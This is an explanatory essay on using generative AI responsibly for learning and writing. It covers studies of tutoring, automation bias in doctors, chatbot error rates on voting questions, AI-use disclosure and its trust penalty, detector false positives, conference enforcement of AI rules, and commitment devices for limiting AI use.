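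Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to the usual rule by letting students on a maths practice site use an AI tutor only after attempting each problem. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Improve Performance and Engagement Without Harming Learning*, suggests that the rule is safe. To show that attempting the problem first helps, a trial would also need a group that could use the same tutor from the start.

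An abstract reposted as *New study on the effects of LLM use* describes essay writers who swapped methods in their fourth session. Those who switched from writing alone to using AI remembered more, and showed more activity in some parts of the brain, than those who switched from AI to writing alone. This doesn't show that drafting first helps, because only the first group was using AI during the measurements, and the difference could come from that rather than from the order. A better test would have everyone write one essay both with and without AI, in a random order, and then test them all a week later.

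*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger warning about hints. It describes a 12-week chess course in which some students got AI tips only at key moments chosen by the software, while others could also ask for tips whenever they liked. The finding in the title counts against a limit such as "ask only for hints", because the learner decides when to ask. A fixed condition, such as making a written attempt before each hint, might help by taking some of that decision away.

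For problems and exercises, a short attempt before asking AI is still sensible, because it takes little effort and gives you something to ask about. When you are reading something difficult and new, there is no good evidence for making yourself wait before asking about a confusing passage.

### From "use AI responsibly" to three instructions

Suppose a student revising confidence intervals for a statistics exam has resolved to "use AI responsibly". The resolution doesn't tell her what to type. These three instructions do, and each follows one of the trials in which guidance helped:

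1. Paste this before practising: "Write five exam-style questions on confidence intervals, without solutions. I'll answer one at a time. Correct me, explain each mistake briefly, then give me a similar question."
2. For each idea that comes up, ask what students most often confuse it with, how the two differ, and what the most important misconception about it is.
3. Take notes during the conversation.

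The first instruction adapts Gallegos's second email. It also has her attempt an answer before she gets any help, because the chatbot can't correct an answer she hasn't written. She can still ask for the solution, but she would have to interrupt the exercise to do so. The second instruction comes from the last two of Hou and colleagues' five requests, and the third comes from the English schools.

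She could make the third stricter by closing the chat and writing the notes from memory, then reopening it to see what she left out. None of these trials tested that version, but the older research on recall supports it.

The instructions need some changes for other kinds of learning. A programmer learning a new library could ask for five short broken programs to repair instead of five exam questions. This would keep the debugging practice that Shen and Tamkin thought their AI users had missed. Someone learning to write essays has no answer key, so he could write a paragraph and ask which claim is weakest and why, without asking for a better version. Nobody has tested either adaptation, and the essay writer's will be harder to stick to because chatbots tend to offer a better version unasked.

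## Check the output and say what AI did

A common safeguard is to use AI only for what you can check. Applied strictly, this would keep beginners away from AI in the subjects where they most need help. A learner who asks a chatbot to explain confidence intervals, for example, may not know enough to tell whether the explanation is right. But checking an answer often takes less knowledge than producing it. A voter who knows no election law can look up a registration deadline on the election office's website, and someone who can't program can run a script on data where they already know the result. A contract translated into a language you can't read is much harder to check.

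The rule has a bigger weakness, which is that people who could check often don't, or they check and still miss the error.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer over signs that it's wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong.

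The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and give less of it to a machine they've come to rely on. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey that makes this argument. A user who has seen a chatbot give fifty right answers has little reason to check the next one closely.

If so, tired or hurried people should do worse, but the evidence is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected only 29 mistakes after right advice. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it did make the experts' errors larger. The experiment didn't test fatigue.

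Generative AI also explains its answers in fluent, confident prose. This probably makes errors harder to notice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Asking the AI for its reasons doesn't reliably help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer to the software more as its answers get harder to check.

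### Doctors given faulty advice

A randomized trial in 2025 tested whether training protects people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients.

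Doctors given the faulty suggestions averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the rest. After adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty suggestions, it was about 28 points on each. The effect may be larger among doctors who read the suggestions, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors should have ignored ChatGPT. Real advice would also rarely be wrong in half of cases.

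In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with links to medical sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When doctors judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so those who already found the AI persuasive may have been more likely to judge that its sources supported it. Still, the result suggests that glancing at a citation to see if it fits may not be enough to catch an error.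 A stricter check would be to answer the question from the source alone and then compare the two answers, though Chanda and colleagues didn't test this.

More accurate software does less damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested software that classifies lung tissue, rather than a chatbot. The software displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those, or 0.2% of all readings, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the error. The best chatbots of late 2026 also make fewer mistakes than the models the doctors used in the other two experiments. People may check less as errors become rarer, but an AI that is wrong 2% of the time can mislead them at most 2% of the time, even if they accept every answer.

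### Twenty unchecked answers

Error rates remain much higher than 2% in some ordinary uses. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products and found that about 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In November 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported the figure for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Gardner (2026) summarises the study's results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

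If someone asks 20 such questions and checks none of the answers, on average 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 of the answers will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.86^20, or about 95%. The table gives the same calculation for two narrower kinds of error that Gardner reports.

| Kind of error | Rate per answer | Average number in 20 answers | Chance of at least one |
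| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or outdated on voting logistics | 14% | 2.8 | 95% |
| Could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% | 1.2 | 70% |
| Clear factual error on any election question | 5.1% | 1.0 | 65% |

The errors probably aren't independent. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three and ChatGPT to one in ten, so the error rate depends on which chatbot a person uses. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Clustering doesn't change the average of 2.8 errors, but it lowers the chance of at least one. In the extreme case, where a chatbot gets all 20 answers right or all 20 wrong, that chance is only 14%. Spot checks work well against clustered errors because finding one error is a good reason to check the other answers.

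Voting rules differ from place to place and change often, so nobody should expect the same error rate for, say, questions about French grammar.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking AI output is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose a chatbot says a café closes at six. Confirming this takes two minutes, and a wasted walk would take ten. If the chance of error is 14%, the expected loss is 1.4 minutes, so it makes sense to go without checking.

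Looking up a registration deadline also takes about two minutes. At a 5.9% chance of being misled, the check is worthwhile if missing the deadline would be worse for the voter than losing about 34 minutes (2 ÷ 0.059). Anyone willing to queue for half an hour to vote should probably look it up. A volunteer who prints the deadline on a leaflet for a thousand households has a far stronger reason to check, since it takes no longer and protects everyone who reads the leaflet. The same arithmetic applies to lawyers, who should look up every citation.

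Whether AI saves time depends partly on how long its output takes to check. If the only way to verify a summary is to read the whole report, a person who needs a reliable summary might as well read the report and write the summary themselves. For a report they would otherwise never open, a rough answer from AI may be better than none.

### Labels, statements and logs

Even when a writer checks a text carefully, readers don't know how it was produced. The shortest form of disclosure is a label such as "Made with AI". It takes almost no effort to add, but readers learn very little from it, because it could mean that AI corrected a comma or wrote the entire text.

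A disclosure statement says what AI did and at which stage. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports interviews with editors of journals on educating health professionals. Most wanted the name of the tool, the task and a sentence accepting responsibility. One editor praised an author who said that AI had suggested paraphrases and ideas for the structure of two sections, and that the author had used only some of these suggestions and had reviewed the ones used. A shorter statement could be enough for a blogger: "Claude suggested the order of the sections and corrected my spelling. I wrote the text and checked the figures against the original reports."

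A full log records the prompts, the answers and the software versions. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues for fuller records in research, where someone may later need to reconstruct what happened. Few readers would want to read several hundred prompts, and a log can expose confidential information or half-formed ideas. For most purposes, it seems best to publish a statement and keep the log private in case anyone questions the work.

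The most detailed evidence on what readers want comes from computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) surveyed 109 researchers for *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*. They found that 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility and 62% wanted to know how a human had overseen the work, while fewer than half cared which model was used. Respondents also rated how necessary it is to disclose AI help with 21 tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Generating artificial data scored 4.0, proposing hypotheses 3.5, writing or editing code 3.0 and finding relevant literature 2.5. Scores rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the human did most of it.

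Authors often disclose less than this. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) develops a form that turns authors' answers into a disclosure statement. One participant wanted to "keep it high level", and several preferred vague descriptions because they worried about how readers would react. A form with specific questions makes it harder to be vague, but authors can still answer untruthfully.

### Reasons to disclose, and not to

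Disclosure lets readers consent, because someone who doesn't want to read AI-written essays or get medical advice from a chatbot can only avoid them if they know AI was used. Disclosure also makes credit more accurate, which is partly why journals require it.

Saying what AI did can also help readers trust a text about as much as it deserves. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that articles flagged by an AI detector were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as those it classed as human-written. A label on such articles might prompt readers to be careful. However, AI use was more common at small local papers, which may have fewer people to check articles, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

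Readers would want to know that AI proposed the hypothesis or interpreted the results, however common AI use becomes. The objection that disclosure becomes trivial once everyone uses AI is right about spelling and grammar corrections. If nearly every author has AI correct their grammar, readers will learn about as much from "AI-assisted" as from "written on a computer", which is a good reason to stop declaring such corrections.

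Stigma is the more serious objection. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that authors may fear a lower score if they declare that AI helped polish their English, and criticism for awkward English if they don't use it. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that declaring help with translation can reveal that the author isn't a native speaker, which may prejudice reviewers. They suggest hiding such declarations until after the review. Readers would still get the information, but it couldn't prejudice the review.

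A reasonable test for disclosing a use of AI is whether knowing about it would change how a reader uses or checks the text. A reader who learns that AI analysed the interviews might want to see the transcripts, but would have no reason to act differently on learning that it removed a few commas.

### The trust penalty

People think less of those who disclose using AI at work, much as they do of those who send AI-written love letters. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that disclosure reduced trust in the person disclosing, even when it was worded differently or was mandatory. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

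*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found the same pattern in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Participants rated employees who used AI as less competent and less motivated, and people expected to be judged this way. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated identical computer code, and those who believed AI had helped rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, so requiring everyone to disclose AI use can harm some people more than others.

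Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. A selfish person might still do better by hiding it. If exposure lost them twice as much trust as disclosure, they would lose less on average by hiding their AI use if the chance of exposure was below one half.

Later work suggests some limits to the penalty:

- It may depend on the evaluator's own habits. In a hiring task that Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describe, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. The penalty may therefore shrink as more people use AI, though the University of Arizona researchers say it's unclear whether it will.
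- It may depend on what AI did. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), as Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise it, readers found human-written research summaries edited by AI the clearest of all and those written entirely by AI the least trustworthy. Without any disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from.
- Software that reviews papers seems to draw a similar line. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty for disclosed AI assistance, but every AI reviewer it tested penalised papers whose authors said AI had done all the work.

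The level of detail may matter as well. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed paragraph. Only the detailed version lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe. Yet about two thirds said they preferred it, and people looked up the articles' sources most often when they saw it.

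This isn't good evidence that detail itself puts readers off, because for lightly edited articles the more detailed disclosure also described more AI use. The single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph mentioned help with structure, language and fact-checking. And if readers trust AI-assisted articles a little less and check their sources more, disclosure may be working as intended.

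### How often authors declare AI use

Authors rarely declare AI use where publishers don't prominently ask them to. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that declared it. AI use grew just as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without.

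*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations about AI use in 3.7% of engineering articles in 2025. The rate was 7.0% at the publisher Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and 1.4% at Wiley and IEEE. Mohapatra and Pruthi found much higher rates at two computer-science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR.

| Texts | Share declaring AI use |
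| --- | --- |
| Journal papers since 2023 | 0.1% |
| 200 American newspaper articles flagged by a detector, 2025 | 3.5% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

Computer scientists probably use AI more than most, but the Elsevier figures suggest that how a publisher asks about AI use makes a large difference to how many authors disclose it. Many who disclose nothing may have missed a sentence in the instructions.

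Declaration and detection pick up different uses of AI, so the gap between them also doesn't measure dishonesty. In *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven papers that disclosed it had AI-like prose. Most of the economists who disclosed had used AI on their data or code, which can't be detected from their prose. He and Bu's method can't distinguish a paper that AI polished from one it wrote, and many journals don't require authors to declare polishing.

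Still, some authors seem to disclose their AI use selectively. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that around 80% of those who disclosed AI use reported proofreading or editing, and only about 3.5% reported generating text. The ratio is very different when researchers answer surveys.

### What ICLR required, and what it got

ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted an unusually broad rule for 2026. Authors had to disclose any use of a language model, from grammar correction to generating ideas, in the paper and on the submission form. Reviewers had to disclose their use too. Authors remained responsible for anything false or plagiarised that the model produced, and the conference could reject a paper without review if its authors broke the rules.

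To enforce this, ICLR used AI detectors only to select papers for a closer look. Because detectors can be wrong, it promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist.

The rule produced many disclosures, but they were not very informative. Of the 12,577 statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi found, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, which researchers consider one of the least important things to declare. Authors accepted responsibility for the result in only 23% of the statements. One statement, which included every detail that readers expect, appeared word for word in 95 apparently unrelated submissions, and a detector classified it as AI-generated.

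ICLR's later *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* replaces the blanket demand with two lists. Every paper must have a section on AI use. Authors must disclose help with tasks such as developing hypotheses, proving mathematical claims, designing experiments, translating and interpreting results. The conference only recommends disclosing help with editing, formatting references and drafting parts of the paper. Its sample statement closely follows one that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed, and it requires authors to name the important tasks for which they did not use AI, which makes the statement harder to copy from another paper without lying.

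### False accusations

AI detectors are much more accurate than they were in 2023. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the most advanced language models can also detect AI writing, with almost no human texts misclassified as AI among 9,687 English documents. This error rate was higher for newer texts, although some of those may really have been AI-written.

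Zero errors in 200 texts is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%. Even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of human essays, a university that scans 20,000 of them will have about 100 false alarms. A student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, by the same calculation as for the voting answers. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on students whose normal style resembles AI's.

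There is disagreement about who those students are. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors have low error rates, so a bias that large is unlikely now, but an average can hide a smaller one. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero gave higher scores to texts with more academic vocabulary and longer words, even when the texts dated from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. A higher score needn't lead to an accusation, since it may still be far below the threshold, but it puts formal writers closer to it.

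Partly AI-written text is harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when it counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI". When it also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, the false positive rate was about ten times as high. There is also no agreed definition of AI-edited text. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI-edited, even if only 2% of the words changed, while Pangram ignores editing below a certain amount. Text whose spelling was corrected with AI could therefore count as AI-edited under the first definition but not the second.

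Detectors also miss AI use. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged only 40% of papers whose authors said they had used a language model, perhaps because many had used it lightly. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that someone wrote a text without AI.

People can also be suspected of using AI even when no one runs a detector. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2025) examines the harm done to writers when others suspect them of using AI. People who write without AI have as much reason as anyone to keep dated drafts or use a program that saves earlier versions. For those who do use AI, a specific statement made with the submission is better evidence than an explanation after an accusation.

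## Write a limit that you can keep

In every class, Schneier explains to his students why some tasks are like going to the gym, but they use AI for them anyway. He sympathises, because their assignments are hard, they are overworked, and they worry about looking bad next to classmates who use AI. They presumably understand the argument already, so repeating it probably won't change what they do.

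You can sincerely set a limit and still break it, because the effort of keeping it comes now and the benefit comes later. Suppose a student needs three hours to write an essay without AI, and thinks what she'll learn is worth five hours of effort. Like many people, she gives only half weight to anything that isn't happening today. On Monday she plans to write the essay on Thursday. The effort and the benefit are both in the future, so they count as 1.5 and 2.5 hours, and she resolves not to use AI. On Thursday the effort counts as the full three hours but the benefit still counts as 2.5, so she opens ChatGPT, even though she values the learning as much as she did on Monday. Economists call this present bias.

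People also have to decide whether to keep a limit on AI use far more often than they do with most resolutions. A programmer who has promised to look for bugs herself has to decide again at every bug, whereas someone who sells their car to drive less decides once. If she has a 98% chance of keeping the rule each time, her chance of getting through 100 bugs without a lapse is about 13% (0.98^100). So she needs a rule that she can go back to after breaking it.

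Other people's use of AI can also make a limit seem foolish. One commenter on Schneier's essay wrote that in a course graded on a curve, they would want "every bit of assistance". Even then, using AI may not help. The Chinese pupils in Strömberg and colleagues' study got better homework marks but worse exam results. However, a pupil sees a classmate's better homework mark within days and may not see the exam result for months.

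### Rules that students never wrote down

Many people already have limits they have never put into words. For *The New Calculator?* (2025), Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues interviewed 26 students at two British universities between December 2023 and February 2024. Seventeen found their university's messages about AI unclear, so they relied on unspoken rules. The most common, which 14 students mentioned, was that AI may assist with your work but not do it for you. Thirteen thought it acceptable to use AI's text if you added something of your own instead of copying it word for word. Four said you should give AI credit for its ideas.

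These rules mainly separate honest work from cheating, and a student can follow all of them without learning much. Fifteen of the 26 used AI to help structure their work, for example by asking for an essay outline with headings and key points. That counts as assistance, although planning the argument may be the most useful part of the exercise.

The rules are also easy to stretch, because they don't say how much editing is enough. A student who rewrites every paragraph in October could change three words in December and still believe she had edited the text.

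Simkute and colleagues asked students what they considered acceptable but didn't check whether they kept to it. The students were volunteers, mostly from the humanities, and were talking about much weaker software than today's.

### Rules that students wrote for themselves

There is very little research on limits people set for themselves. The most direct study comes from a programming course at a large American university. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, asked all 217 students to write a "GenAI Contract" in autumn 2025. Harm reduction, an idea from public health, means helping people make better decisions about something they may do anyway, instead of demanding that they abstain. The course already let students use AI if they said what it had helped with, so the contract could be stricter than the course's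 rule.

In the second week, each student wrote down at least one goal for the course and at least one guideline for using AI. The form's suggested wording was "I will … when … because …", which is close to an if-then plan, but students could write the guideline however they liked. They returned to the contract in weeks 5 and 11, after each of two supervised exams, to say how they had used AI and whether they wanted to change anything. Students got a little credit for filling in the forms, whatever they wrote, and nobody enforced the contract.

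Some of the guidelines were exact. One student would turn to AI after trying for five minutes, and another after 30 to 40 minutes. Others allowed themselves to use it only when they were working alone or couldn't ask the teaching staff.

Of the 217 students, 211 wrote a contract and 185 completed the last form. Their answers fell into several groups, which overlap:

- 108 students (58%) said that the contract had changed how they thought about using AI.
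- 46 (25%) already had an approach and said that the contract hadn't changed it.
- 23 (about one in eight) forgot about the contract between the check-ins.
- 21 (11%) valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure, often from a deadline.

The 58% is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the contract changed what students did. On the last form, students reported whether the contract had changed their "GenAI usage or thinking about it", so a student could truthfully answer yes and use AI exactly as before. Students were also writing to their own instructors, and may have thought the instructors wanted a yes. There was no control group, and some students would have thought harder about AI after a disappointing exam even without a contract. Padiyath and colleagues also don't compare the students' exam results.

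The 11% is probably too low. The 32 students who didn't complete the last form may have been more likely to drop their rules, and some who did complete it may not have wanted to admit dropping theirs.

A contract can't help someone keep a limit they don't want, and not everyone in the second group was trying to use less AI. One student preferred to "get the points and not understand" because they just wanted a degree and a well-paid job.

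Some students forgot their rules, which is an easier problem to fix. They had written them in an online document that they had to open only three times during the course, but they made their decisions about AI elsewhere, while looking at an error message. Several suggested weekly check-ins, and one wanted something like a screen-time limit for AI. Padiyath and colleagues similarly conclude that following a guideline took self-control in hundreds of separate decisions, while using AI freely took none, and that many students couldn't keep that up through willpower.

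### A guardrail with an off switch

A guardrail should spare learners some of those decisions, but those who want the full solution can often get it anyway. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) looked at what students do when they can turn a guardrail off. For one week's lab in a large introductory programming course, they provided an AI assistant that would explain ideas and help find errors but wouldn't give the solution unless students clicked a "See Solution" button.

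Of the 885 students who did at least one of the three short tasks, 440 pressed the button at least once, and 122 (14%) pressed it on all three. Their lecturer had told them they were welcome to use the button, so they weren't breaking a rule.

Most of those who didn't press the button wanted to solve the problems themselves. The most common reasons for pressing it were being stuck and wanting to check an answer. Some pressed it because they were short of time or curious about what the AI would write. A few blamed themselves, and one asked the course not to "give us the option to be lazy".

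The students who pressed the button on all three tasks averaged 66 on the course's supervised tests, against 73 for those who never pressed it. This doesn't show that seeing solutions lowered their scores. Students who pressed it on one or two tasks averaged 72 and 73, about the same as those who never did. The tasks were also worth only about 0.1% of the final mark, and seeing three solutions could hardly lower someone's average by seven points across two midterms and a final exam. It's more likely that students who were already struggling needed the solutions more.

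The assistant itself may have led some students to use the button. With the guardrail on, it had no access to the problem description, so a student who explained the problem badly may have got poor help.

Deadlines mattered less than one might expect. About a third of the students who started the lab on the first day pressed the button, and about half of those who started on any later day did. The proportion was no higher on the last day, even though weaker students tended to leave the lab until then and some said they had pressed the button because they were late.

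### Promises to a conference

Breaking a personal limit usually carries no penalty. But in 2026, two large machine-learning conferences asked people to make promises about their AI use and punished those who seemed to have broken them.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two rules for its paper reviewers. One banned AI. The other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML asked reviewers which rule they preferred, and did not impose the ban on anyone who had asked for the second rule.

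*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under ICML's ban had used AI in 795 reviews. Those reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban, and the reviewers caught were a little less than 5% of the about 11,000 it covered. Nearly every ICML paper must have an author who reviews other people's papers (Library Learning Space, 2026). The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author reviewing to meet this requirement had broken the ban.

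The organisers had put hidden markers in the papers, which could leave traces in an AI-written review. A person then checked every suspicious case. ICML calculated the chance of even one false accusation at about one in 10,000, so these reviewers had almost certainly used AI. But the method mainly caught careless people. It could miss reviewers who reworded the AI's text, used AI only to understand the paper, or knew about the markers, which were public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

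Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found signs that many more reviewers had broken the ban. They sent an anonymous survey after the reviews were finished and ran an AI detector on a sample of the reviews. The table compares the results.

| Measure | Under the full ban | Under the partial rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews with traces of the hidden markers | 1.5% | 2.9% |
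| Reviewers who said they had used AI at all | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who said they had broken their own rule | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that a detector judged partly or wholly AI-written | 52% | 65% |

None of these figures is a reliable count of broken promises. The survey percentages come from the 732 reviewers under the ban and 425 under the partial rule who chose to respond, and the survey left out anyone the organisers had caught. The detector's 52% is probably too high, because detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI's, and even the ban allowed grammar checkers that use AI. The share of reviewers who broke the ban is probably well above the 5% who were caught, and the survey's 22.5% is the best available guess.

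The last row of the table covers only reviewers who were willing to accept either rule and whom ICML then assigned to one at random. The ban therefore seems to have reduced AI use, even though many people broke it. However, the conference wrote the rule and could enforce it, so a private resolution might have a weaker effect.

Reviewers who wanted the ban seem to have kept it better than those who accepted it. The detector classified 59% of reviews from the first group as human-written and 47% from the second, though each figure is uncertain by about six percentage points. Believing in a limit may help people keep it, but reviewers who asked for a ban may have been using less AI to begin with.

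Reviewers who had used AI in ways that might have been inappropriate often cited the number of papers they had to review and a lack of time. Others weren't sure which uses were appropriate. This uncertainty is a particular problem for the partial rule, since a reviewer who asks AI to explain a proof may also learn that the proof is wrong.

Researchers disagreed about the punishment. Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes one critic who thought it would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and lead them to avoid the ban in future. Others wanted more conferences to do the same. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey thought unenforceable rules mostly punish honest reviewers.

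The other conference, NeurIPS (2026), had trouble with authors in its position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view. Authors had to write the final text substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and had to confirm this when they submitted. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18%) and asked for proof by 15 June that another 123 had followed the rule.

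This is weaker evidence of broken promises than ICML's, because it depends on an AI detector. The organisers rejected 77 papers on the detector's score alone. They rejected another 79 on a slightly lower score combined with other grounds for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors, which proves little about the paper itself. In the remaining 22 cases, the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared any use. The organisers didn't normally allow appeals against any of these rejections.

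They had tested the detector on passages from ten older papers, and it never flagged a use that the rule allowed. It also never flagged a passage in which AI had written a fifth of the text or less, so it probably missed some authors who broke the rule. Ten papers are too few to show how often the detector would be wrong among 969.

Some of the authors may also have thought they were keeping their promise. The organisers themselves call terms such as "copy-editing" "inherently ambiguous", and an author who had AI rewrite every sentence without changing the argument might well describe that as copy-editing.

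### If-then plans

If people break limits because they have to decide again each time, deciding in advance with an if-then plan should help. In 2006, the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans. On average, people who made one did about 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals than people who didn't. That is a large effect for a one-sentence plan, but the estimate may be too high because journals tend to publish successful experiments.

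The tests did not involve generative AI. According to Padiyath and colleagues, the analysis also shows that if-then plans work better for starting a new behaviour than for changing a strong habit. A student starting a course may therefore benefit more from a plan than a programmer who has pasted every error into a chatbot for two years.

It probably helps to decide in advance what you'll do instead of asking AI. For example, a programmer whose rule is "If I get an error, I'll write down which line I suspect and why" has a first step to take, which she wouldn't have if her rule were only "If I get an error, I won't ask Claude."

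Making a plan isn't always enough. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on online courses, where people often mean to study and don't. In one study, writing down a concrete study plan raised the completion rate by about 29%. But in a trial with 18,043 learners, inviting people to schedule their lectures in advance didn't make them more likely to persist.

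### Commitment devices

A commitment device goes further than a plan. In another of the earlier studies, learners who could set themselves a daily time limit on distracting websites studied 24% more and were 40% more likely to finish the course.

Meenakshi V and colleagues tried a stricter device in an online web-development course in India with 946 enrolled learners. Partway through the course, they limited access to two-hour slots that learners had booked. The 317 learners who made bookings turned up for 87% of them, but just over a minute of watching counted as turning up. They studied for at least half of the slot in 55% of cases. The 180 who had been studying before the change and then began booking went from an average of 1.01 study days a week to 1.33.

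Learners weren't randomly assigned to make bookings, so the rise could partly be because those who made them were keener or further into the course. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone learned more. They did find that learners kept 89% of the bookings they made for the same day and 74% of those they made for the next day. People may therefore be more likely to keep a limit if they decide each morning which tasks to do without AI than if they decide on Sunday for the whole week, though nobody has tested this.

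These devices were meant to get people to study. Phones are a better comparison for AI limits because they are also a tempting tool within easy reach. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song randomly gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a way to set daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, but those who had the option spent about 16% less time on social media and other tempting apps over 12 weeks. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it before they were tempted.

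A daily time limit suits scrolling better than AI, because a student can paste in an essay question and copy the answer in two minutes. Blocking chatbots at particular times would make more sense. Someone who writes in the morning could block them until noon, so that they write the first draft themselves and can still use AI in the afternoon to criticize and check it.

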